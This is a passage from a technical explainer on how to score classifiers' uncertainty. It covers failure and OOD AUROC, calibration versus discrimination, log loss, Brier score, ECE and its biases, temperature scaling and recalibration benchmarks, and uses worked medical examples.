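| Failure AUROC | uncertainty | wrongly classified photographs | correctly classified photographs |
| OOD AUROC | uncertainty | out-of-distribution inputs | ordinary test inputs |

Class AUC evaluates the classifier's predictions, while failure AUROC and OOD AUROC evaluate its uncertainty score. The positives in failure AUROC are each method's own mistakes, so they differ between methods. OOD AUROC requires only a record of where each input came from, not class labels.

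A high failure AUROC doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities either. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to two differently designed networks that outline brain tumours in scans. The networks had almost equal failure AUROCs, 0.977 and 0.975, but on one clinically important part of the tumour their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.170 and 0.915. The 0.915 is probably inflated, because the team left out points with a predicted probability of 0.1 or less unless they really were tumour. Each tumour point in that range therefore added a gap of at least 0.9, while the correctly dismissed points that would have offset it were excluded.

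### Changes that accuracy and AUC cannot detect

With two classes, accuracy depends only on whether each predicted probability falls above or below a threshold, usually 0.5. For a diseased eye, predicted disease probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as correct.

Class AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, leaves it unchanged. Halving every probability is one such change, but it can alter the accuracy because 0.8 becomes 0.4 and crosses the 0.5 threshold. A strictly increasing change that keeps every score on its own side of 0.5 alters neither accuracy nor AUC, however far it moves the probabilities.

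Failure AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the uncertainty scores, but it can change under one that preserves only the order of the class probabilities. For example, two photographs with disease probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 have uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.4, measured as one minus the larger of the two class probabilities. Halving the disease probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2 changes the uncertainties to 0.4 and 0.2, which reverses their order.

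### Two models with the same ranking and different probabilities

Suppose two models predict whether each of 1,000 test patients has a disease. Both give the same 500 patients a high score and the other 500 a low score. The disease is present in 400 of the high-score group and 100 of the low-score group. Model A outputs 0.8 for the high group and 0.2 for the low group, while Model B outputs 0.99 and 0.01.

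Both models correctly classify 400 diseased patients in the high group and 400 healthy patients in the low group, so both have an accuracy of 0.80. The AUC is the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. The diseased patient is in the high group with probability 0.8 and the healthy patient with probability 0.2, so the diseased patient scores higher with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and the two tie with probability 0.32. Both models therefore have an AUC of $0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80$.

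| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Class AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score (mean squared error) | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| NLL (negative log-likelihood, the mean cross-entropy) | 0.50 | 0.93 |

In the high group, 80% of patients have the disease, so model A's prediction of 0.8 is exactly right and model B's prediction of 0.99 is 0.19 too high. In the low group, model B's prediction is 0.19 too low. Most of the gap in NLL comes from the 200 misclassified patients, each of whom contributes $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$ under model B and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.6$ under model A.

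The failure AUROC is 0.50 because each model gives all 1,000 patients the same uncertainty, 0.2 for A and 0.01 for B. Neither model's uncertainty could help a clinic choose which patients to refer for a second opinion, even though both models have a class AUC of 0.80.

Suppose that leaving a diseased patient untreated does nine times as much harm as treating a healthy one. For a patient with probability $p$ of disease, the expected harm is $9p$ without treatment and $1-p$ with it, so treatment is better when $p$ exceeds 0.1. Doctors who rely on model A treat everyone, because the model assigns even the low group a probability of 0.2. They treat 500 healthy patients, for a total harm of 500. Doctors who rely on model B leave the low group untreated, because its assigned probability of 0.01 is below the threshold. They treat 100 healthy patients and miss 100 diseased ones, for a total harm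 of $100 + 900 = 1{,}000$.

The harm has doubled even though accuracy and AUC are the same. This result depends on the treatment threshold, since the two models lead to identical decisions at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for treatment under NICE Framingham, compared with 110 under QRISK2-2011. Choosing by AUC would have meant treating nearly twice as many men as eligible because of a 0.005 difference in AUC.

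The same pattern appears when different types of model are trained on the same task. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models of deep vein thrombosis had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. The neural network was well calibrated, but the random forest overestimated the risk in parts of its range and the support vector machine underestimated it. Models with similar AUCs could therefore give the same person quite different risk estimates.

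Readers often can't check whether reliability differs, because many papers don't report calibration. *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases* reviewed 71 studies, of which 70 reported an AUC and 30 reported nothing about calibration.

### Rare diseases and changed base rates

If 5% of screened patients have the disease, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of 0.95. Its class AUC is 0.50, which is one reason medical researchers prefer AUC.

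AUC can also mislead when positives are rare. Suppose models A and B are used at a clinic where 5% of patients are diseased, and still give a high score to 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy. Among 1,000 patients, 40 of the 50 diseased and 190 of the 950 healthy get a high score. Accuracy is still 0.80, and so is AUC, because AUC compares one diseased patient with one healthy patient regardless of how many there are of each. But only 40 of the 230 high-scoring patients, or 17%, have the disease, compared with 80% before.

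Model A, which was perfectly calibrated, now has an ECE of 0.29. Model B's is still 0.19, because its output of 0.01 for the low group happens to be close to the new frequency of 0.013. The Brier score and NLL haven't changed, and are still better for A.

If only the base rate has changed, the developer can correct the model by adding the logarithm of the ratio of new to old disease odds to each patient's log-odds. Here the added term is $\ln\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.5/0.5} = -2.94$, which turns model A's 0.8 into 0.17 and its 0.2 into 0.013, the exact frequencies in the new clinic. *Risk prediction models for incident type 2 diabetes in Chinese people* similarly adjusts each logistic model's constant term, and notes that this does not change discrimination, the ability to tell cases from non-cases.

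The base rate is often not the only thing that changes. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Its predicted risks were too high on average and also too extreme, although the higher base rate alone would have made them too low. The correction above would have raised them further. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the local patients improved the calibration.

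The AUC can change between clinics. It stays constant only if diseased patients have the same distribution of scores in both places, and healthy patients do too. *Model-Based ROC Curve* points out that differences in case mix can alter a model's measured discrimination. If a new clinic sees mostly borderline cases, the AUC may fall even though every predicted probability is correct.

### The argument for choosing by AUC

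Many evaluators still rank models by AUC, for a good reason. Developers can often repair poor calibration after training, but they cannot repair poor discrimination in the same way. Temperature scaling, the most common repair for neural networks, divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. Model B's log-odds are $\pm\ln 99 = \pm 4.60$ and model A's are $\pm\ln 4 = \pm 1.39$, so dividing model B's by about 3.3 gives model A's. But no recalibration can separate the 400 diseased patients in the high group from the 100 healthy ones, because they all have the same score.

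Judging uncalibrated models by their probabilities can therefore lead to the wrong choice. Suppose model C puts 450 diseased and 50 healthy patients in the high group, and 50 diseased and 450 healthy patients in the low group. It outputs 0.999 for the high group and 0.001 for the low group. Its AUC is 0.90, but its NLL is 0.69, worse than model A's 0.50. After recalibration to 0.9 and 0.1, model C's NLL falls to 0.33. Recalibration can't improve model A's NLL, because model A is already calibrated.

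*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examined a model with an AUC of 0.81 but poorly calibrated probabilities. Recalibration cut its Brier score from 0.26 to 0.21. By contrast, a fall-risk model had an AUC of 0.825 in the older patients it was developed for but 0.696 in people with learning disabilities. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* concludes that recalibration alone may not be enough for this group and that the model may need new predictors.

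Even when recalibration succeeds, it can change which patients a model flags, so a hospital that recalibrates also has to reconsider its cut-off. In the malnutrition study, the share of malnourished patients the model detected fell from 0.75 to 0.35 after recalibration, while the share of other patients it correctly cleared rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Logistic recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so the shares changed because the cut-off now fell at a different point in that order.

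Recalibration can also work less well on new patients. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* reduced one model's calibration intercept, which should be 0, from 0.81 to 0.04, but it rose to 0.13 on a separate test set. Checking calibration takes a lot of data, too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At a base rate of 5%, reaching that minimum takes about 4,000 patients.

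So the argument for AUC holds when the user has enough labelled data from where the model will be used to recalibrate it. A model used without recalibration should be judged on the probabilities it outputs. A comparison can cover both cases by recalibrating every method in the same way, as Song and colleagues did for their ultrasound classifiers, and reporting the scores before and after.

### Whether accurate methods also have good uncertainty

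By the same argument, failure AUROC and OOD AUROC are important because recalibration does little to improve either ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that order-preserving recalibration doesn't bring a classifier that abstains on doubtful inputs closer to an ideal one. In its experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking.

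With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, logits of (1.8, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −10) give largest probabilities of 0.75 and 0.73. Dividing the logits by 2 changes these to 0.55 and 0.62, so the second input now ranks higher. The temperature is chosen to fit the probabilities, and these swaps are a side effect.

This matters in practice because the most accurate method isn't always the one that ranks its uncertainties best. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested ten detectors of malicious Android apps, and four variants of another system, on new apps from a 30-month period. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps caught with the share of alarms that were right. At all four monthly labelling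 budgets, the method with the highest F1 was not the one whose confidence best separated right from wrong predictions.

OOD detection can fail in accurate networks too. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles and dropout networks of many sizes on varying numbers of CIFAR-10 images. For a given training set, larger networks were generally more accurate. Yet large networks trained on few images had an OOD AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to be more uncertain about CIFAR-10 images than about photographs of house numbers. The paper describes accuracy and epistemic uncertainty as uncorrelated, but it bases this on a visual comparison of heat maps, not a calculated correlation.

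In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods on the same ResNet-18 architecture. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images that each had labels from about fifty people. They ranked the methods by accuracy and by several uncertainty tasks. In selective prediction, the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs to reduce its loss on the rest. The regret task is similar but counts only the loss beyond that of the best possible prediction. Both use normalised areas, which aim to score the ordering of inputs separately from the model's overall error. In active learning, the uncertainty determines which images to label next.

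The table gives the rank correlation between test accuracy and each task. A positive value means that more accurate methods tended to do better.

| Task | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| OOD detection, similar images | 0.28 |
| OOD detection, very different images | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.05 |
| Selective prediction (log loss, Brier, error rate) | −0.33, −0.34, −0.55 |
| Regret (log loss, Brier, error rate) | −0.28, −0.01, −0.34 |

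With fourteen methods, a correlation between −0.53 and 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only the −0.55 falls outside that range, and it partly reflects the choice of uncertainty score. It uses each method's epistemic estimate, whereas the paper's results for total uncertainty give about −0.37. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because the methods ranked similarly across seeds on each task.

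Last-layer Laplace and NatPN, a successor to the posterior network, had accuracies of 0.948 and 0.947, but their OOD AUROCs on similar images were 0.87 and 0.26, so NatPN's score would have worked better reversed. The deep ensemble was the most accurate method and the best at this kind of OOD detection, but ranked seventh in selective prediction under log loss. The evidential network ranked first on that measure but twelfth in accuracy.

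On the paper's other datasets, which include plankton, tree species and the apparent ages of faces, the correlations vary more widely. With CIFAR-10 included, they range from −0.27 to 0.72 for OOD detection and from −0.55 to 0.64 for the normalised areas, so accuracy does not reliably predict either. But active-learning performance had a correlation with accuracy of between 0.54 and 0.92 on the seven image-classification datasets from the same collection where the team tested it. This is less surprising, because the active-learning score is itself the accuracy of the retrained network.

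## Scoring predicted probabilities: proper scores and calibration error

Recalibration reversed the log-loss ranking of models A and C because log loss is the exact sum of two kinds of error, and recalibration can remove only one of them. The Brier score is also such a sum. Expected calibration error (ECE), the most widely reported alternative, measures only the kind that recalibration can remove, and it is hard to estimate.

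### Log loss and the Brier score

Let $y_k$ be 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for every other outcome. For a predictive distribution $p$, the two scores are

$$\ell_{\log}(p,y) = -\sum_k y_k \ln p_k, \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{Brier}}(p,y) = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$$

Papers scale the Brier score differently. With two classes, the sum above is twice the squared error of the disease probability, so model A's 0.160 becomes 0.320. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) divides the sum by the number of classes, which gives 0.160 again.

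A score is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. If these are $q_k$, the expected log loss and Brier score of a report $p$ are

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}(p_k - y_k)^2 = \sum_k q_k(1-q_k) + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Only the last sum in each line depends on $p$. It is the KL divergence in the first line and a sum of squares in the second. Both are zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so reporting any $p$ other than $q$ gives a worse score on average.

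The absolute error of the disease probability lacks this property. For an eye with an 80% chance of disease, a report of $p$ has an expected absolute error of $0.8(1-p) + 0.2p = 0.8 - 0.6p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. A developer who chose hyperparameters by absolute error would favour overconfident networks. The error rate is proper only in a weak sense, because a report of 0.51 has the same expected error rate as a report of the true probability, 0.8.

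Log loss and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. If a model lowers the probability it gives the true outcome from 0.01 to 0.0001, its log loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2, while its two-class Brier score rises only from 1.96 to 2.00. A single probability of zero can make the average log loss infinite. Even so, Ashukha and colleagues found that the two scores were highly correlated across a wide range of image classifiers.

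### Splitting a score into calibration and refinement

Take all the inputs that receive the same prediction $p$, and let $c$ be the frequencies of the outcomes among them. The two equations above hold for this group with $c$ in place of $q$. The group's average loss is therefore a divergence $d(p,c)$ between prediction and frequency, plus a remainder $e(c)$ that does not depend on the prediction. Averaging over all groups gives

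$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \mathbb{E}[d(f(X),C)] + \mathbb{E}[e(C)]$$

where $f(X)$ is the prediction for input $X$ and $C$ contains the frequencies in its group. The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. For log loss, $d$ is the KL divergence and $e$ the entropy. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance and $e$ is $\sum_k C_k(1-C_k)$. Refinement error is low when most groups consist almost entirely of one class.

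The table splits the log loss of the three models from the earlier examples and of a model that predicts the base rate of 0.5 for every patient.

| Model | Log loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| B (0.99 and 0.01) | 0.929 | 0.429 | 0.500 |
| C (0.999 and 0.001) | 0.692 | 0.367 | 0.325 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

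Model C and the base-rate model have almost the same log loss, though model C sorts 90% of patients correctly and the base-rate model sorts none.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove an equivalent description that makes both parts easier to estimate. A recalibration function $g$ replaces each prediction $p$ with another prediction $g(p)$. It cannot separate two patients who received the same $p$, so the best it can do is report the frequencies in each group. It follows that

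$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)]$$

Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove, and refinement error is the part that would remain. An evaluator can estimate both by fitting a recalibration function and measuring the loss before and after.

With a finite sample, the evaluator has to restrict the choice of function. If every photograph has its own predicted probability, an unrestricted function could map each probability to that photograph's label, and the refinement error would appear to be zero. Berta and colleagues restrict the choice to temperature scaling for neural networks, so any miscalibration that temperature scaling cannot repair counts towards the refinement estimate. Calibration error and refinement error tend to reach their lowest values at different epochs, which matters for early stopping.

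### Expected calibration error

ECE attempts to measure calibration alone. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the largest probability in each prediction, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a two-class retina classifier makes these 200 predictions:

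| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 80 | 0.95 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.090. A reliability diagram shows the same data as a bar chart. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), for example, draws one bar per bin, with its height equal to the bin's average outcome, and marks the distance to the average prediction. For the data here, the first bar would be slightly above its bin's average prediction and the other four would be below theirs. The diagram would therefore show that the classifier is mostly overconfident,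 which the ECE alone does not show.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging the first two bins gives 40 photographs with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.60. The gap between confidence and accuracy disappears and the ECE falls to 0.080, because underconfidence in one bin cancels overconfidence in the other. Merging bins can never raise the ECE on a given dataset, so a paper that uses five bins has an advantage over one that uses fifteen.

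Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. With 200 predictions and 15 bins, the ECE was systematically well above zero, because each bin's accuracy varies by chance and the absolute value makes every deviation positive. For the five bins in the table, a normal approximation gives an average ECE of about 0.045 for a perfectly calibrated classifier, so half of the 0.090 could be noise.

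A larger test set shrinks this bias, but at any given size the bias can differ between methods. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gave all 200 photographs a confidence of 0.95 would have an average ECE of only about 0.012, because accuracy varies less when it is close to 1 and all the photographs share one bin. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that this classifier was better calibrated than the other perfectly calibrated one.

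ECE also ignores every probability except the largest. Suppose a classifier assigns each eye in a group probabilities of 0.6 for mild disease, 0.3 for moderate and 0.1 for severe, and that 60% of the eyes turn out to have mild disease and 40% severe. The top-class gap is zero, although severe disease is four times as common as predicted.

The base-rate model has an ECE of zero, apart from sampling noise, and is useless for deciding whom to refer. Because of such cases, a developer can't safely tune a network on ECE. Ashukha and colleagues note that an infinite temperature, which makes every class equally likely, would minimise it. (This holds exactly when the classes are equally common.)

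### Attempts to repair it

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced two variants. One of them, the static or classwise calibration error, bins the probabilities of each class separately and averages the errors over the classes. In the example with three grades of disease, the gaps are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the error is 0.2. With 1,000 classes, however, most probabilities and most gaps are close to zero, so the average is small for almost any model.

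Adaptive calibration error sets bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. A thresholded version also discards very small probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues tested the thresholded version on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and found that its ranking of methods changed with the threshold and the number of bins.

Roelofs and colleagues likewise found that bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width. They also proposed using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they estimated the true calibration error by fitting smooth curves and checked which of three recalibration methods each metric would select. The usual ECE selected the same method as the estimated true error for three classifiers, and the new version did so for seven.

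Smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average of the difference between outcome and prediction, giving nearby confidences the most weight. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the software searches for the averaging width that equals the resulting score, whereas an older metric with the same name uses a fixed width of 0.01. The base-rate model still scores zero with smoothing. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore plots calibration together with sharpness, which measures how far the recalibrated probabilities are from the base rate. On a fixed dataset, higher sharpness means lower refinement error.

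According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate the squared calibration error without further assumptions. If every input has a different confidence, the evaluator sees only one outcome at each confidence level and must assume something about how neighbouring levels relate.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error as the loss that recalibration removes on data held out from fitting it. For the absolute gap that ECE targets, they use a recalibration function $\hat g$ only to guess whether each prediction $f_i$ is too low or too high. With two classes, the estimate is

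$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\hat g(f_i) - f_i\bigr)\,(y_i - f_i)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has the disease. A correct guess adds the true gap on average and a wrong guess subtracts it, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true error.

To test it, the team took predictions from real classifiers of tabular data and drew new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. Most two-class estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the held-out versions. ECE with equal-count bins was still statistically tied with the team's default estimator in accuracy, and the older estimators ranked the models on each two-class dataset better. With three or more classes, the new estimator was the most accurate of five, although its estimate was typically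 only 72% of the true absolute calibration error. For two-class comparisons, ECE with equal-count bins therefore remains a reasonable diagnostic if the test set is large and identical for every method.

### When the prediction is a number

Many networks predict a quantity such as blood pressure, and their predictive distribution is a curve over possible values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to this case. If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, then

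$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y \le z]$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. At each threshold, the integrand is the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast, so the true distribution minimises the expected value of the integral. The score has the same unit as the outcome. For a normal prediction with mean 120 mmHg and standard deviation 10 mmHg, the CRPS is 2.3 mmHg if the outcome is 120 and 14.5 mmHg if it is 140. If the network predicts a single value with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute error.

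Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. For 95% intervals it should be close to 95%, but a model can achieve this without using any information about individual patients. Suppose blood pressure in a population is normally distributed with mean 130 and standard deviation 20. A model that gives everyone the interval from 91 to 169 has 95% coverage. So does a model that predicts each patient's pressure with a standard error of 10 and gives intervals half as wide. An even less informative model could reach 95% coverage by giving an unlimited interval to a random 95% of patients and an interval that contains no possible value to the rest.

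Average width makes both tricks visible, so an evaluator should report it next to coverage. CRPS accounts for both width and coverage in one number. In the example, the expected CRPS is 11.3 mmHg for the population-wide prediction and 5.6 mmHg for the individual one.

The choice among these metrics can determine which technique ranks best. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) applied eight techniques to signals from optical pulse sensors to detect an irregular heartbeat and estimate blood pressure. The best technique depended on the metric, on how the technique expressed its uncertainty, and on whether the team measured reliability over the whole test set or within smaller groups. CRPS and NLL can also vary considerably between training runs.

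### Temperature scaling as a common baseline

Temperature scaling, which earlier turned model B's probabilities into model A's, puts one positive number $T$ into the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the value that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. The predicted class stays the same, and fitting a single number carries little risk of overfitting. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all calibration error in a simple two-class model with equally common classes and normally distributed features that have the same covariance in both classes. If one class is more common, the method also needs a constant term.

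In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues argued that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after tuning each method's temperature to its best value. Their clearest evidence came from deep ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Giving each member a different random crop of the image worsened the ensemble's log loss, but after temperature scaling, the ensemble with random crops did better than the one without them. Cropping had improved the predictions but worsened their calibration, and the raw log loss mainly reflected the worse calibration.

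The correction also narrowed the gap between Bayesian and plain networks. On two ResNets and a wide ResNet, plain networks usually matched networks with variational weights, a Laplace approximation or dropout once each used its best temperature. Part of the apparent benefit of those methods had come from less extreme probabilities, which a plain network could also produce by fitting a single temperature.

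To avoid setting aside training data, the team split the test set in half at random, fitted the temperature on each half and scored the other, and repeated this five times. This treats all methods equally, but the results apply to users who have labelled data from the same source as the test set.

For methods that average several predictions, experimenters should fit the temperature after averaging, because averaging can make calibrated predictions underconfident. Suppose half of all eyes are diseased and two calibrated ensemble members each give an eye a 0.8 probability of disease, based on independent evidence. Each has odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the correct probability is 0.94, but the average is still 0.8. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites earlier work showing that an ensemble of calibrated members can be underconfident.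 The same procedure works for dropout, and for evidential and posterior networks, if the logarithms of the final mean probabilities serve as logits.

### What CalArena found

Temperature scaling is one of many recalibration methods, and a benchmark that always uses it might favour networks whose errors it happens to correct. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of recalibration methods so far. It uses stored predictions for 1,791 pairs of a dataset and a trained model, most involving tabular data and 41 involving images. For each pair, it fits the methods on validation predictions and scores them on test predictions, so it compares them on the same underlying classifier.

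Their main metric is the Brier score before recalibration minus the Brier score after it. The decomposition justifies this choice because recalibration cannot lower refinement error. Any improvement must therefore come from calibration, and a method that erases useful distinctions between predictions gets a lower score. They preferred the Brier score to log loss because log loss can be infinite. On one group of tabular datasets with several classes, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, worsened the average Brier score by only 0.0006 but the log loss by 0.28. The difference is probably because its lowest and highest steps can predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

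The table shows average improvements, multiplied by 100, for the method with the best Brier score in each of three groups, as well as for temperature scaling and histogram binning with equal-count bins. Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin. With several classes, the team applied it to each class separately and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

| Data | Method | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy |
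|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, two classes | Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| | Histogram binning | −0.44 | 2.44 | −0.57 |
| Images, several classes | Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 8.87 | 0.83 |
| | Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0.00 |
| | Histogram binning | −5.10 | 6.69 | −10.92 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 3.84 | 0.00 |
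| | Temperature scaling | 0.32 | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| | Histogram binning | −65.06 | 2.84 | −73.73 |

In the first group, histogram binning ranked first of all methods by ECE and last by Brier score. The differences in Brier score in that group are small and uncertain, but those on ImageNet are not. On ImageNet, binning reduced the ECE but also cut accuracy by 74 percentage points.

Averaged over the benchmarks, smooth functions with few or well-regularised parameters did best. With two classes, the best methods were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the logits and beta calibration, which all fit a logistic curve to the log-probabilities. With several classes, structured matrix scaling did best. It recombines the log-probabilities of all classes, with a penalty that favours simple combinations. Ordinary matrix scaling has as many parameters but a weaker safeguard against overfitting, and it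 made the image classifiers worse. On the classic tabular two-class models, no method reliably improved the original predictions.

The team ran every method with fixed hyperparameters because tuning the slower ones would have taken too long. A method with poor defaults may therefore rank lower than it would after tuning. The tree-based methods had the advantage of early stopping by cross-validation but still generally performed worse than dedicated methods. The four researchers who built the benchmark also developed quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, and the default penalties of structured matrix scaling already adapt to the number of classes and samples. Others can use the published code and predictions to test different settings.

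Temperature scaling seems a sensible step to apply to every method when comparing uncertainty methods on an image backbone. It achieved about four fifths of the best method's Brier improvement on the multiclass image data and about three quarters on ImageNet. Where it leaves much miscalibration, an experimenter could add one of the stronger methods, provided every network gets the same treatment. In the same experiments, fitting on log-probabilities was never significantly worse than fitting on the original logits, which supports applying temperature scaling to methods that output only probabilities.

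### Calibration out of the box

Scaling everything does remove a difference that some users care about. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that three methods on one backbone have these log losses:

| Method | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Dropout's lead of 0.08 over the plain network comes entirely from better calibration, which temperature scaling can also provide, so the lead matters only to a hospital that has no labelled photographs of its own to fit the temperature. The ensemble still leads after scaling, so it probably also separates diseased from healthy eyes better.

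Evidence suggests that recalibration removes some published gains. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues in which changes to the training loss improved calibration before recalibration but not after it. Reporting only the results before recalibration would overstate how useful such a loss is to anyone who can recalibrate.

Temperature scaling can also change which settings are best. Ashukha and colleagues found that milder random crops kept their ImageNet ensembles calibrated without any correction, but that severe crops could give much better results after scaling. An experimenter who tunes on unscaled log loss would choose the mild crops, even though the severe ones might do better once the network is scaled. Settings should therefore be tuned on scaled log loss if the network will be scaled in use, and on unscaled log loss otherwise.

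The issue remains with pretrained backbones. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated, but tend to lose this calibration during fine-tuning over several epochs. This is another reason to also report scores from before recalibration.

Scaled log loss may add little to what accuracy already shows about which method is better. Across the networks that Ashukha and colleagues tested, its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 for unscaled log loss. Metrics of how well the uncertainty ranks errors therefore become more important after recalibration.

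## Scoring how well uncertainty finds errors

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most popular methods for improving calibration either do nothing for error detection or make it worse. On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, lowered the failure AUROC from 0.93 to 0.85 with almost no change in accuracy. Which method is best at error detection can also depend on the metric, mainly because some metrics count highly confident errors much more heavily than others do.

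### The risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, a classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

Suppose network P classifies 20 photographs and gets three wrong. When its answers are ranked from most to least confident, the errors are 11th, 13th and 15th. If the clinic accepts the ten most confident answers, coverage is 0.5 and selective risk is zero. Accepting 12 gives a selective risk of 1/12, or 0.083. Accepting all 20 gives the ordinary error rate, 0.15.

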